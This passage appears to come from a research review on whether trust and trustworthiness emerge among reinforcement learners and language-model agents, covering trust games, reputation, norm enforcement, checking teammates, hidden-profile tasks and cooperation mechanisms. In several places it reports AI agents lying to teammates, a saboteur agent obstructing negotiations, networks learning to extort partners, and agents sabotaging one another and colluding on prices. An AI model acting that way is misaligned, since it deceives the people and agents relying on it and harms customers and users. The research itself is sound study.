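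Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, let both sides learn, and their results are much less encouraging than those of *Decoding trust*. They simulated 240 trustors and 120 trustees with fixed roles and matched them at random in every round. The temptation to be dishonest was mild. With a tripled stake and a typical setting, an honest trustee kept 1.5 and a dishonest one got about 1.81, compared with 3 in the running example. Even so, successful trust, in which a trustor hands over a stake and a trustee honours it, never averaged more than 21% of encounters. In most of the settings they followed over time, it peaked at 9% to 19% after 3,000 to 4,000 rounds and then fell to between 4% and 13% by round 12,000. When they extended the runs to 36,000 rounds, successful trust kept declining in two settings and recovered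 late in a third.

Successful trust rose when the stake grew by a larger factor, but only because trustors invested more often. As the factor went from about 3.8 to 5.4, the share of encounters in which trustors handed over their stake rose from 13% to 34%, while the share of those stakes that trustees honoured went from about 50% to 47%. Most of the extra investment came from trustors that Guo and colleagues had designed to count a loss at half its size. When the stake quadruples, such a trustor gains by investing if at least a third of trustees are honest. A trustor that counts losses at full size needs half of them to be honest, and one that counts losses double needs two-thirds.

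The simulation's settings may explain why trustees learned so little. A trustor meets any particular trustee once in 120 rounds on average. Its opinion of that trustee takes eight betrayals in a row, or nearly 1,000 rounds, to fall from the middle to the lowest of the three levels it can distinguish. Trustors cannot see how a trustee has treated others, and reputation affects only the trustee's own reward, as a small bonus. Betrayal therefore has almost no consequences, and the result is what game theory predicts when partners change and information about past behaviour does not spread.

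*Decoding trust* concludes that experience and concern for the future are enough for trust to emerge, and the 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues repeats this conclusion. Guo and colleagues' trustees did not become trustworthy, although they learned just as slowly and had discount factors of 0.8 or 0.95. The studies also differ in other ways, since Guo and colleagues' players moved at random 5% of the time and their runs were far shorter. Until someone varies these features one at a time, it is safer to limit the conclusion to lasting pairs.

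### Choosing partners

Letting agents choose their partners removes the protection that random matching gives cheats. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma under both arrangements. With random matching, they quickly learned to defect and never learned anything else. With partner selection, they went through phases in which different strategies dominated, and after about 15,000 episodes they mostly cooperated. This pattern held on average over 14 runs.

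*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) explains, in its summary of this line of work, how agents that can see reputations learn to prefer partners with a record of cooperating. Cooperators then cluster together, share the gains and leave defectors with few partners. This matches the evolutionary models with partner choice, except that each agent in these simulations learns both whom to choose and how to behave, and can change its behaviour after being chosen.

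Other researchers have added reputation directly to Q-learning in the trust game. The review by Zheng and colleagues reports a grid model with second-order norms, which, like the leading eight, also depend on the recipient's reputation. In that model, Q-learning led to a wider variety of stable strategies than imitation did, and group wealth could rise even where the temptation to betray was strong. In a model of larger, overlapping groups, reputation significantly raised both trust and wealth. However, wealth is an awkward measure of trustworthiness because betrayal in the basic trust game does not reduce the pair's total wealth.

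### Learning against other learners

An agent that learns by trial and error treats its partner as part of the environment, but the partner is also learning, so the environment keeps changing. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) note that agents that each pursue their own reward often end in mutual defection in social dilemmas, which are games where each player's self-interest leads to an outcome that is worse for all.

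According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate under much the same conditions as in the trust game, when they retain past experience and take future rewards into account. They sustain cooperation by repeating a move that went well and switching after one that went badly. Near the limits of these conditions, one player can earn much more than the other even when cooperation is stable.

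In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a different remedy, summarised by Weis and colleagues, in which each agent estimates how its own behaviour will change its partner's next learning step and steers that step in its own favour. However, the agent must assume that its partner follows a particular learning rule, and this assumption is inconsistent if the partner uses the same method. Later methods avoided this problem by dividing agents into fast learners and slow learners that observe and shape the fast ones.

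Weis and colleagues found that varied opponents can replace this machinery. They trained neural networks to play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each network reading the whole history of the current game before each move. In half of the games a network played another learner, and in the other half it played a simple program that cooperated with randomly drawn probabilities. The network had to infer from the play which kind of opponent it faced. The learners came to cooperate with one another under both training methods the researchers tried.

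The result disappeared when networks either trained only against another learner or received a description of the opponent at the start of each game. In both cases, they ended in mutual defection.

To find out why the networks learned to cooperate, Weis and colleagues studied the steps of the process separately. A network that meets many kinds of opponent learns to adjust to each one during the game, which makes it exploitable. When they froze such a network and trained a new one against it, the new network learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating while taking the larger share for itself. When they then set two extorters against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and further training made the change permanent.

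This is good evidence on the test of origin, because the more elaborate of the two training methods started from networks that had seen only games between random strategies, and no part of the reward favoured cooperation as such. It is weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because the training that led equals to cooperate also led networks to exploit a partner that could not retaliate. The cooperation may also depend on the networks' limits. Every game ended after 100 rounds, which in theory should unravel cooperation from the last round backwards, but Weis and colleagues note that networks this small play such a game much as they would an endless one. A more capable learner might detect the approaching end and stop cooperating.

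In a reinforcement-learning version of their model of users and AI developers, Bashir and colleagues also found that trustworthy development was robust only when several user strategies coexisted. If all users behave alike, developers have only one pattern to learn, and they can exploit it if it includes no checking.

### Agents that share a world

In all these games, an agent picks from a short list of moves such as "cooperate" or "betray". Other researchers place learners in small simulated worlds where they move about, find food and get in each other's way.

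Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, gave each agent a number between −1 and 1 that they call trust. It rises when recent outcomes are good, falls when the agent suffers harm or unfairness, and influences how much the agent experiments. Over 30 runs on a grid with resources that need time to recover, agents with this number clashed less and left more resources standing than the same learners without it. In a second environment, four units of food travel down a tower with one agent on each of four floors. An agent may eat up to two units, so two greedy agents at the top leave nothing for the two below. The agents with the trust number kept survival high and returned to moderation after the researchers forced them to be greedy for long periods.

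The designers supplied much of what the study calls emergent. The agents do not identify one another, so the number measures how well things have been going, not how reliable any partner is. The experiment shows that a built-in habit of caution can protect a shared resource even when agents receive only individual rewards. It leaves open whether agents without the habit would learn it from their peers.

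### Norms learned from punishment

Agents can also teach each other rules by punishing those who break them. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) and *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), using neural networks that foraged for berries. Eight agents at a time moved around a two-dimensional world and saw only the pixels near them. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 time steps after an agent ate a berry of that colour, every further berry was worth only 1 point to it. Because agents ate many other berries in between, they found it hard to learn which one had poisoned them.

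Any agent could fire a beam at another, which took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In one condition the poisonous berry was taboo. The other agents saw anyone who ate it change colour, and whoever then hit that agent gained 15 points. Eating the poisonous berry could now bring an immediate loss worth almost nine berries, which is far easier to learn from than a delayed decline. Agents avoided the poison better and the group did better overall, even though each successful punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points.

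The researchers then added a pointless rule, a taboo on a harmless berry. With this addition, agents learned to enforce and obey the rules faster, and overall returns rose further. The 2020 paper reports that the benefit came in the middle stages of learning.

A second taboo helps because it gives agents more offenders to practise punishing. Punishment requires an agent to recognise a marked offender, approach it and aim, and these skills are the same for every rule, whereas compliance requires it to learn which particular berry to avoid. With more practice, agents become competent enforcers sooner, and reliable enforcement makes it easier to learn what to avoid, including the berry that is actually harmful.

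Agents enforce the pointless rule as readily as the useful one because an offender changes colour and hitting it earns 15 points, whichever berry it ate. An agent could tell the rules apart only by working out the poison's delayed effect, which the taboo makes unnecessary. Agents would presumably enforce a harmful rule too. If the researchers had marked agents that helped outsiders, the learners would have had the same reason to punish them.

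Köster and colleagues chose the rules and set the reward for punishing, so their agents learned to uphold norms but did not invent any. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, did not specify the norms. Their agents can see every act of punishment in the group, and part of each agent learns from these acts to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved. Norms emerged, but the designers had built in a motive to punish in line with the group, so the study assumes that agents are willing to enforce norms.

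Agents can sometimes learn norms without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer rules from how others behave. Newcomers quickly pick up the rules by watching experienced agents, the rules survive as the population changes, and groups can converge on shared rules even when they start with none. The agents comply with whatever norms they infer, but the paper leaves open what would motivate them to comply. Motivation is the harder question for trustworthiness, since a trustee usually knows what the trustor expects and has to decide whether to do it.

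### Strengths and limits of the method

Simulations give researchers control that experiments with people cannot. Researchers can start learners with empty tables, which makes the origin of a behaviour clear, and later read the scores to see why a trustee stopped betraying. They can also copy learners partway through a run. Guo and colleagues saved their whole population at round 3,000 and ran several copies forward, changing the conditions in some but not others, so that any difference between them came from the change and not from their earlier history.

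One of those comparisons also shows how easily a design choice can be mistaken for a finding. Its players saw one of three labels for the state of their environment. At one setting, letting the label change while all payoffs stayed fixed raised successful trust from 3.2% to 4.3% of encounters. When players see a new label, they use rows of their tables that they have never filled in, so they begin by choosing at random and invest more than they had learned to. At least part of the apparent gain in trust may therefore come from players that had not yet learned anything about the new label.

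The simulations are also weaker evidence of how long learning would take than of what it can produce. Zheng and colleagues ran each case for 100 million rounds, and the pattern settled after about a million. At one round a minute, the pattern would take almost two years to settle, and the full run would take about 190. With a fixed learning rate and a fixed share of random moves, the early period of distrust lasts much longer. Agents that learn this slowly would betray one another many times before trust arose, and a real trustor would probably have left by then.

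The small sets of moves are also a limitation. In DeepMind's summary of the berry study, Köster and colleagues argue that a modeller who uses a payoff table must know in advance how everyone's actions combine to produce rewards, and that learning how to carry out a choice may matter as much as making it. Their result depends on that learning, since a pointless rule helps only if enforcement takes practice. A trustee that can only return half or keep everything cannot return a little less than it promised, blame a delay or do careless work that looks finished.

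A match with human behaviour would not establish which learning process produces that behaviour either. In their review, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns, and that behavioural experiments have not yet directly tested the core principles of the reinforcement-learning account.

These simulations offer almost no evidence about trustworthiness toward outsiders. Their agents can harm partners, rivals or the group's shared food supply, but nobody outside the group has anything at stake. Pricing algorithms differ in that customers pay higher prices when the algorithms learn not to compete with each other.

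## Experiments on whether language-model agents learn whom to trust

A language-model agent may already tend to trust or suspect others before it meets any partners, so an experimenter who wants to know what it learned from them has to separate those tendencies from the effect of experience. Asking the agent is not enough, because it can call a partner reliable without giving anything up. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) therefore measures trust by what an agent gives up to check a teammate's work. When checking requires a sacrifice and a wrong answer can be fatal, an agent that does not check is accepting the risk that its teammate is wrong.

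### Paying to check a teammate

In Chen's game, four agents, A to D, try to escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent starts by seeing only its own puzzle. For the other three, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape score their remaining coins, and agents that die score nothing.

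A, B and C run on the model under test. D follows a script that sets in advance in which games it gives a wrong answer. Nobody tells the others when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from a volunteer's death or from conflicting answers to D's puzzle.

The agents keep a running summary from one game to the next. Chen compares them with copies of the same model that reason normally within a game but remember nothing from earlier ones. If the agents with memory check less than these copies, Chen counts the difference as trust. This applies the removal test to trustors. Chen tested two models each from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The table gives the average number of checks per game.

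| Model | No memory, D right | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D never failed, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, cut its checking by about 40% from an already low level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

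Wiping the summary removes what agents have learned about playing the game as well as about D. The last two columns give a cleaner comparison because all the agents have memory and only D's record differs. Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked much more if D had failed once at the start. Sonnet checked equally often either way, so learning the game may explain much of its drop.

Agents also withdrew trust after giving it. In another version, D was right for three games and then wrong for two. In the games where D was right, Opus made 2.51 checks per game, compared with 1.33 in the version where D never failed, and Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

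The models differed in whom they checked. After D failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its copies without memory. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 28% and 3%. The two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, aimed only about a quarter of their checks at D and the rest at teammates that had done nothing wrong. When D was wrong in both of the first two games, the Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at it.

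Trust returned more slowly than it had formed. A D with a clean record escaped most checks within a few games, while one that started with a failure regained trust gradually, and with most models did not fully regain it within eleven games. Suspicion lasted longest when failures came close together. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a D that had failed in games one and two, but only 24% at one that had failed in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen argues that an agent that only counted failures would not behave like this, and suggests that agents remember a partner's record as a short story, in which two failures in a row amount to "D is unreliable". Both models made almost the same total number of checks under either pattern, so the timing of failures affected whom they checked rather than how often they checked.

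Gemini 2.5 Flash's results illustrate the harm of never trusting. In the games where D sometimes failed, its agents made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1's and volunteered half as often. Only 44% of them survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of their deaths came from random elimination after nobody had volunteered. However, this was the main cause of death for every model, including GPT-5.1 (68%), because an agent dies in every round without a volunteer. Constant checking might do better in a game with more time. A weaker model may also check and hesitate because it cannot settle on an answer, in which case more trust would not have saved its agents.

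GPT-5.1, which checked least, earned the most coins in every condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest. The order of the other models depended on how reliable D was. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per game with a reliable D but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet earned 3.08 and 2.71 in the same two conditions.

Chen ran each model only five times with the reliable D and ten times with each pattern of failure. The large drops in checking are clear even with so few runs, but the differences between models are only descriptive.

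### When a check is worth its price

Checking a partner can be sensible rather than a sign of distrust. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best decision exactly. In each scenario, an agent makes three decisions in a row about a partner, such as whether to rely on it, test it, help it or take over its work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three points in 97% of the scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of them.

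Most models paid for tests they did not need. In 32 scenarios the best first move was to skip testing, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Some of these tests were useful but overpriced. In one scenario, a test that cost 0.30 reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests could not improve the agent's later decisions at all.

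Sonnet 5 also passed up evidence that it could have gained through ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent has two advisers who each recommend a route. Reserving both routes has an expected cost of 1.837 in the first round, compared with 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only that at least one route worked, not which adviser was right. Relying on one adviser gives clearer evidence and reduces the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 scenarios with this structure, Sonnet 5 chose the option with the lower first-round cost 14 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

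The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent judges its partners. Chen's comparison avoids part of this problem by keeping the model and the price of a check the same and changing only the agent's experience. It can show that agents adjust their checking in the right direction, but not that they check the right amount. Chu and Huang found that agents can adjust in the right direction and still miss the right level. In one scenario, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly chose a more protective contract after a partner's failure than after a success, but bought too much protection in both cases.

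### Liars and lone witnesses

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests of two opposite errors, believing a liar and ignoring a lone witness. In the first test, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the agent that a scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlap, a lie eventually contradicts what honest scouts report, so an agent that keeps track of who contradicts whom can work out who is lying.

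Anthropic compared the agents with a policy of believing every report and a policy of ignoring the liar as soon as contradictions reveal it. Newer Claude models came closer to the second policy. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The other test is a hidden-profile task, which social psychologists developed to study human groups. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, for instance in hiring or buying property, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but additional facts, each known to only one agent, show that the other option is better. For the group to choose well, an agent that holds a decisive fact has to mention it, and the others have to give it more weight than the apparent consensus.

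A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. In 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, less often than a coin toss would.

Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical in general would fix one of these errors and worsen the other. In both tests, an agent may hear one report that contradicts several others. Among the scouts, the lone dissenter is probably the liar, but in the hidden-profile task it is the witness. Suppose an agent believes a lone dissenter with probability a in both tests. It errs with probability a when the dissenter is lying and 1 − a when the dissenter is right. Greater scepticism lowers a, which makes the first error less likely and the second more likely by the same amount. To reduce both, the agent needs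 information that distinguishes liars from witnesses, such as a record of their past reports.

Other experiments show both errors. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a partial view of an object's movements and asked where it ended up. Together the agents always had enough information to answer. When all of them were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. This fell to 14.2% when an agent that knew the final position lied about it. Of the three models tested, Grok 4.5 did best with honest partners and worst with a liar, as one would expect if it was more open to what other agents told it. Honest agents also kept repeating the lie after the liar had left.

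Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, found that agents that doubted an honest warning did worse than those that did not. Four agents choose among four rooms, three of which contain food. An agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point, and only one agent knows which room it is. The paper examines 79 games in which the informed agent honestly steered the others away from it. Of the agents that openly doubted the warning, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that did not. This is a correlation, and the agents that doubted may have differed in other ways.

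In another version, the experimenters told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, but did not say who. Someone then entered the death room in only 1 of 229 games with an honest informed agent, compared with 88% in the original version. Informed agents also explicitly named the room more often, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, telling agents that one of them knew gave them a reason to listen without making them more credulous in general.

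Excessive scepticism explains only part of the failure in hidden-profile tasks. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 earlier models and found that groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. In one task, four agents choose where to take refuge. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. An agent needs both facts to work out that the bridge is a bad route.

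When Li and colleagues made every agent state all it knew in the first round, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents accepted what the others told them, but without this requirement the important facts had not come up. Instructing one of the four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 31%.

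General scepticism can also have almost no downside. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when every agent in a debate had received false information, one sentence warning them that extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The warning did no measurable harm when the information was true. These agents could attempt the questions without the extra information. In a hidden-profile task, by contrast, an agent that rejects what the others tell it is left with facts that favour the wrong answer.

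### Turning a record into a trust score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn a partner's record into a number:

trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

After 8 good observations and 2 bad ones, trust is 9/12 = 0.75. That is above the two-thirds a trustor needs to justify handing over the stake in the one-shot trust game.

With no observations, the score is 0.5. One good observation raises it only to 0.67, because the added numbers act like one extra good observation and one extra bad one. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible value of the partner's reliability is, given the record. The score is the average of that distribution, assuming all values seemed equally likely at the start.

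The basic rule ignores the order of observations, so unlike the agents in Chen's game, it would give the same score to a partner that failed twice in a row and to one whose two failures were far apart. It also counts every observation equally, so a partner could build up trust in small matters and then betray it in a large one.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) used a modified version in a repeated negotiation. Each game counts as one observation, so 8 good and 2 bad acts in the first game count as 0.8 and 0.2, giving a score of 1.8/3 = 0.6. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight after every game. If the partner kept behaving the same way, the totals for good and bad acts would approach 8 and 2, and the score would approach 0.75.

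### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Five parties, including a city transport office, a privacy coalition and a couriers' guild, negotiate a project with five open issues. Each party scores the options privately and has a minimum score below which it prefers no deal. One party is a saboteur that wants no deal and hides this behind plausible objections. An agreement needs four of the five votes, so the honest parties can pass a deal without the saboteur. The same parties play 20 games, and in each game at least seven possible deals would satisfy all four honest parties. When they negotiate, the only information agents have from earlier games is a private trust score for each of the others.

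Sarker and colleagues compared scores produced by the beta rule, by a fixed list of five measures of obstruction, and by criteria that the agents chose themselves. In the main setting, honest agents ranked the saboteur below every other party in 82.5 to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. The best method depended on the model, but the beta rule was reliable for both models they studied closely. It gave honest parties scores of 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur 0.42 to 0.51, about the score of a stranger. Agents reported few clearly bad acts by the saboteur, so it stood out mainly for its lack of good acts.

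Agents given trust scores without instructions on how to use them did not reach agreement significantly more often. Agreement rose when Sarker and colleagues also explained what the scores meant and how to use them in proposals and votes. With one tough bargainer among the honest parties, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in 68.5% of games, up from 45.5% without trust scores. With two tough bargainers, the largest gain was 12 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained up to 16 points with one tough bargainer but showed no significant gain with two.

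The instructions alone did not produce these gains. Agreement fell by about 5 points in three of four comparisons when every score stayed fixed at 0.5, and it did not change significantly when the scores were random.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust scores the trust–agreement gap. It is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its existing scores under the best possible instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that raises agreement sets a minimum for the gap. The researchers took scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and gave them to agents that had instructions. With one tough bargainer and scores from the beta rule, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66%. The gap was therefore at least 30.5 percentage points, and better use of the same scores would have avoided almost half of the failed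 negotiations.

A tough bargainer often rejected an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, and its vote combined with the saboteur's to defeat the deal. In the main setting, this happened in about 90% of the failed games among Gemini agents with trust scores. The bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. Instructions also affected proposals. Agents with both instructions and scores designed 41 to 52% of the proposals examined to pass without the distrusted party's vote, compared with 19 to 37% when they had only scores and at most 13% when they had no scores.

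Agents sometimes distrusted honest parties. When Gemini agents used the fixed list of measures, more than two-thirds of their votes on proposals from parties they distrusted were on proposals from honest parties, mostly tough bargainers. An agent that bargains hard for its principal can look like a saboteur. The results come mainly from two of the six models tested. The other four either reached agreement in over 94% of games without any trust scores or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

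Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found a related problem in small models trained on mathematics and programming questions. Each model saw the answers of two peers, one that had been right in all five earlier rounds and one that had been wrong in all five. In a later test, the researchers reversed the roles, so that the reliable peer was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy usually changed little, because the models were mostly judging the answers themselves. On mathematics questions where the peers' reasoning was visible, one model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% after the reversal.

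Zhou and colleagues got better results by separating the two tasks. They first showed a model only the record and had it describe each peer's reliability, then gave it the new question along with that description. Even without further training, this raised one model's accuracy on programming questions from 50% to 76%.

### Partners that could not reform

In the game-theoretic models, discerning trustors give trustees a reason to be honest, but the partners in these experiments could not respond to it. D's mistakes followed a schedule, and the lying scout lied at a fixed rate. Sarker and colleagues' saboteur could change its tactics, but they had instructed it to prevent agreement and had set its minimum score higher than any deal could reach. The experiments show that agents can learn from experience whom to trust, but not that the trusted agents became trustworthy. Testing that requires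 partners that choose their own conduct, and such partners do not always choose well. Anthropic reports other experiments in which agents with conflicting tasks sabotaged one another's work and competing sellers colluded on prices.

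## Experiments on whether language-model agents become trustworthy

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four games where an agent gains by letting its partners down, then added rules that in theory make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. They told every agent to maximise its own points and had the models play against each other and against copies of themselves.

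### Four games and four mechanisms

In the trust game, the trustor has already given the trustee 1 unit and decides whether to hand over 4 more. The trustee's business quadruples everything it holds, and the trustee either shares the result equally or keeps it all. Both players decide at the same time.

| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor invests | 10 each | Trustor 0, trustee 20 |
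| Trustor holds back | Trustor 6, trustee 2 | 4 each |

The trustee always earns more by keeping everything. The trustor gains from investing only if the trustee shares more than half the time.

The second game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. The third was a public goods game in which each of three players can put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half and is then split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 points more and the other gets 2 points less. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads both down to 2.

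When the agents played a game just once, the recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed nothing in about 80% of public goods games.

Under the first mechanism, repetition, an agent kept the same partner, had an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, it met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A more detailed version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and their partners before them. Under mediation, players could delegate their move to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. A contract attached a payment between the players to each action and took effect if everyone signed. The agents proposed and voted on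 the mediators and contracts.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved. Universal defection counts as 0% and universal cooperation as 100%.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% |
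| Reputation, more detailed record | 23% | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% |

Contracts and mediation did best overall, but their success is weak evidence of trustworthiness because they remove the temptation to betray. Suppose a contract requires a trustee that keeps everything to give the trustor 11 points. If the trustor invests, the trustee then earns 9 points by keeping everything and 10 by sharing, so a trustee that shares is taking the larger payoff. Repetition and reputation leave the temptation in each round and penalize betrayal only in later rounds.

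In the trust game, too, betrayal doesn't change the pair's total, which is 20 if the trustor invests and 8 if it holds back. The last column therefore measures how often trustors invested, not how often trustees shared. Under repetition, trustors invested about 89% of the time. Most trustees probably did share, because trustors could see the last three rounds and would have lost by investing in a trustee that usually kept everything.

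Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who keep switching to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, this switching reduced the gain from cooperation from 7% to 2%. With repetition, it raised the gain from 59% to 99%, and with mediation or contracts, to about 100%. The models did not learn during the simulation. Those that cooperated well with one another became more common, and those that did badly among them disappeared.

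### Why reputation did less than repetition

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation as an equilibrium, but universal defection also remains an equilibrium, as in other repeated games.

With a reputation mechanism, every model except the two Gemini versions defected in 50 to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Later partners saw that record, and agents defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

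Tewolde and colleagues suggest further reasons, which they did not test. Free-riding may be easier to get away with when partners keep changing. A few defectors can also spoil the records of everyone they meet, because bystanders have to work out who was at fault. The agents' written reasoning fits this account. Under reputation, the agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their reasoning and never appealed to reciprocity, though they sometimes did under repetition.

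With a more detailed record, the gain from cooperation fell from 32% to 23%, although in theory the extra detail should help to settle who was at fault. The models may handle long histories badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cutting the detailed record from three rounds to two raised the gain from 36% to 54%, although lengthening it to four rounds also raised it slightly, to 41%. With the simpler record, agents cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. Each combination ran only three times, so some of these differences may be noise.

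### Strategies that pass between generations

Selection can also act on strategies while the language model stays the same. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tried this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* with twelve agents playing a donor game, a version of Nowak and Sigmund's model in which the recipient receives twice what the donor gives up. No two agents meet twice. The donor sees what share the recipient gave away when it was last a donor, what share the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and the same information one step further back. After twelve rounds the richer half survives, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations.

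Over five runs per model, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of their five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial generosity must pass a threshold for cooperation to grow. Five runs are too few to establish this, but if such a threshold exists, the outcome depends partly on how generous the model is from the start.

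The researchers also let donors spend their own resources to punish a recipient by taking resources away. Claude's societies were richer with this option, although its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so either the threat of punishment was enough or the improvement was chance. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

More information about third parties seemed to help in the donor game, unlike in CoopEval. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, Claude's cooperation grew less and Gemini's small improvement disappeared. The amount of text may explain the difference between the studies, since donors saw a chain of at most three donations, while CoopEval's detailed record branches through every earlier partner. The studies also used different models and games.

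*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the donor game for giving every donor information from a central record and for having a fixed end, so that cooperation is not an equilibrium. The second criticism is weaker than it looks, because the agents did not know how many rounds there would be and so could not reason backwards from the last one.

A more serious problem is that selection may not have caused the rise in donations. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude makes a strategy slightly more generous whenever it rewrites it, donations will rise even if the survivors are chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

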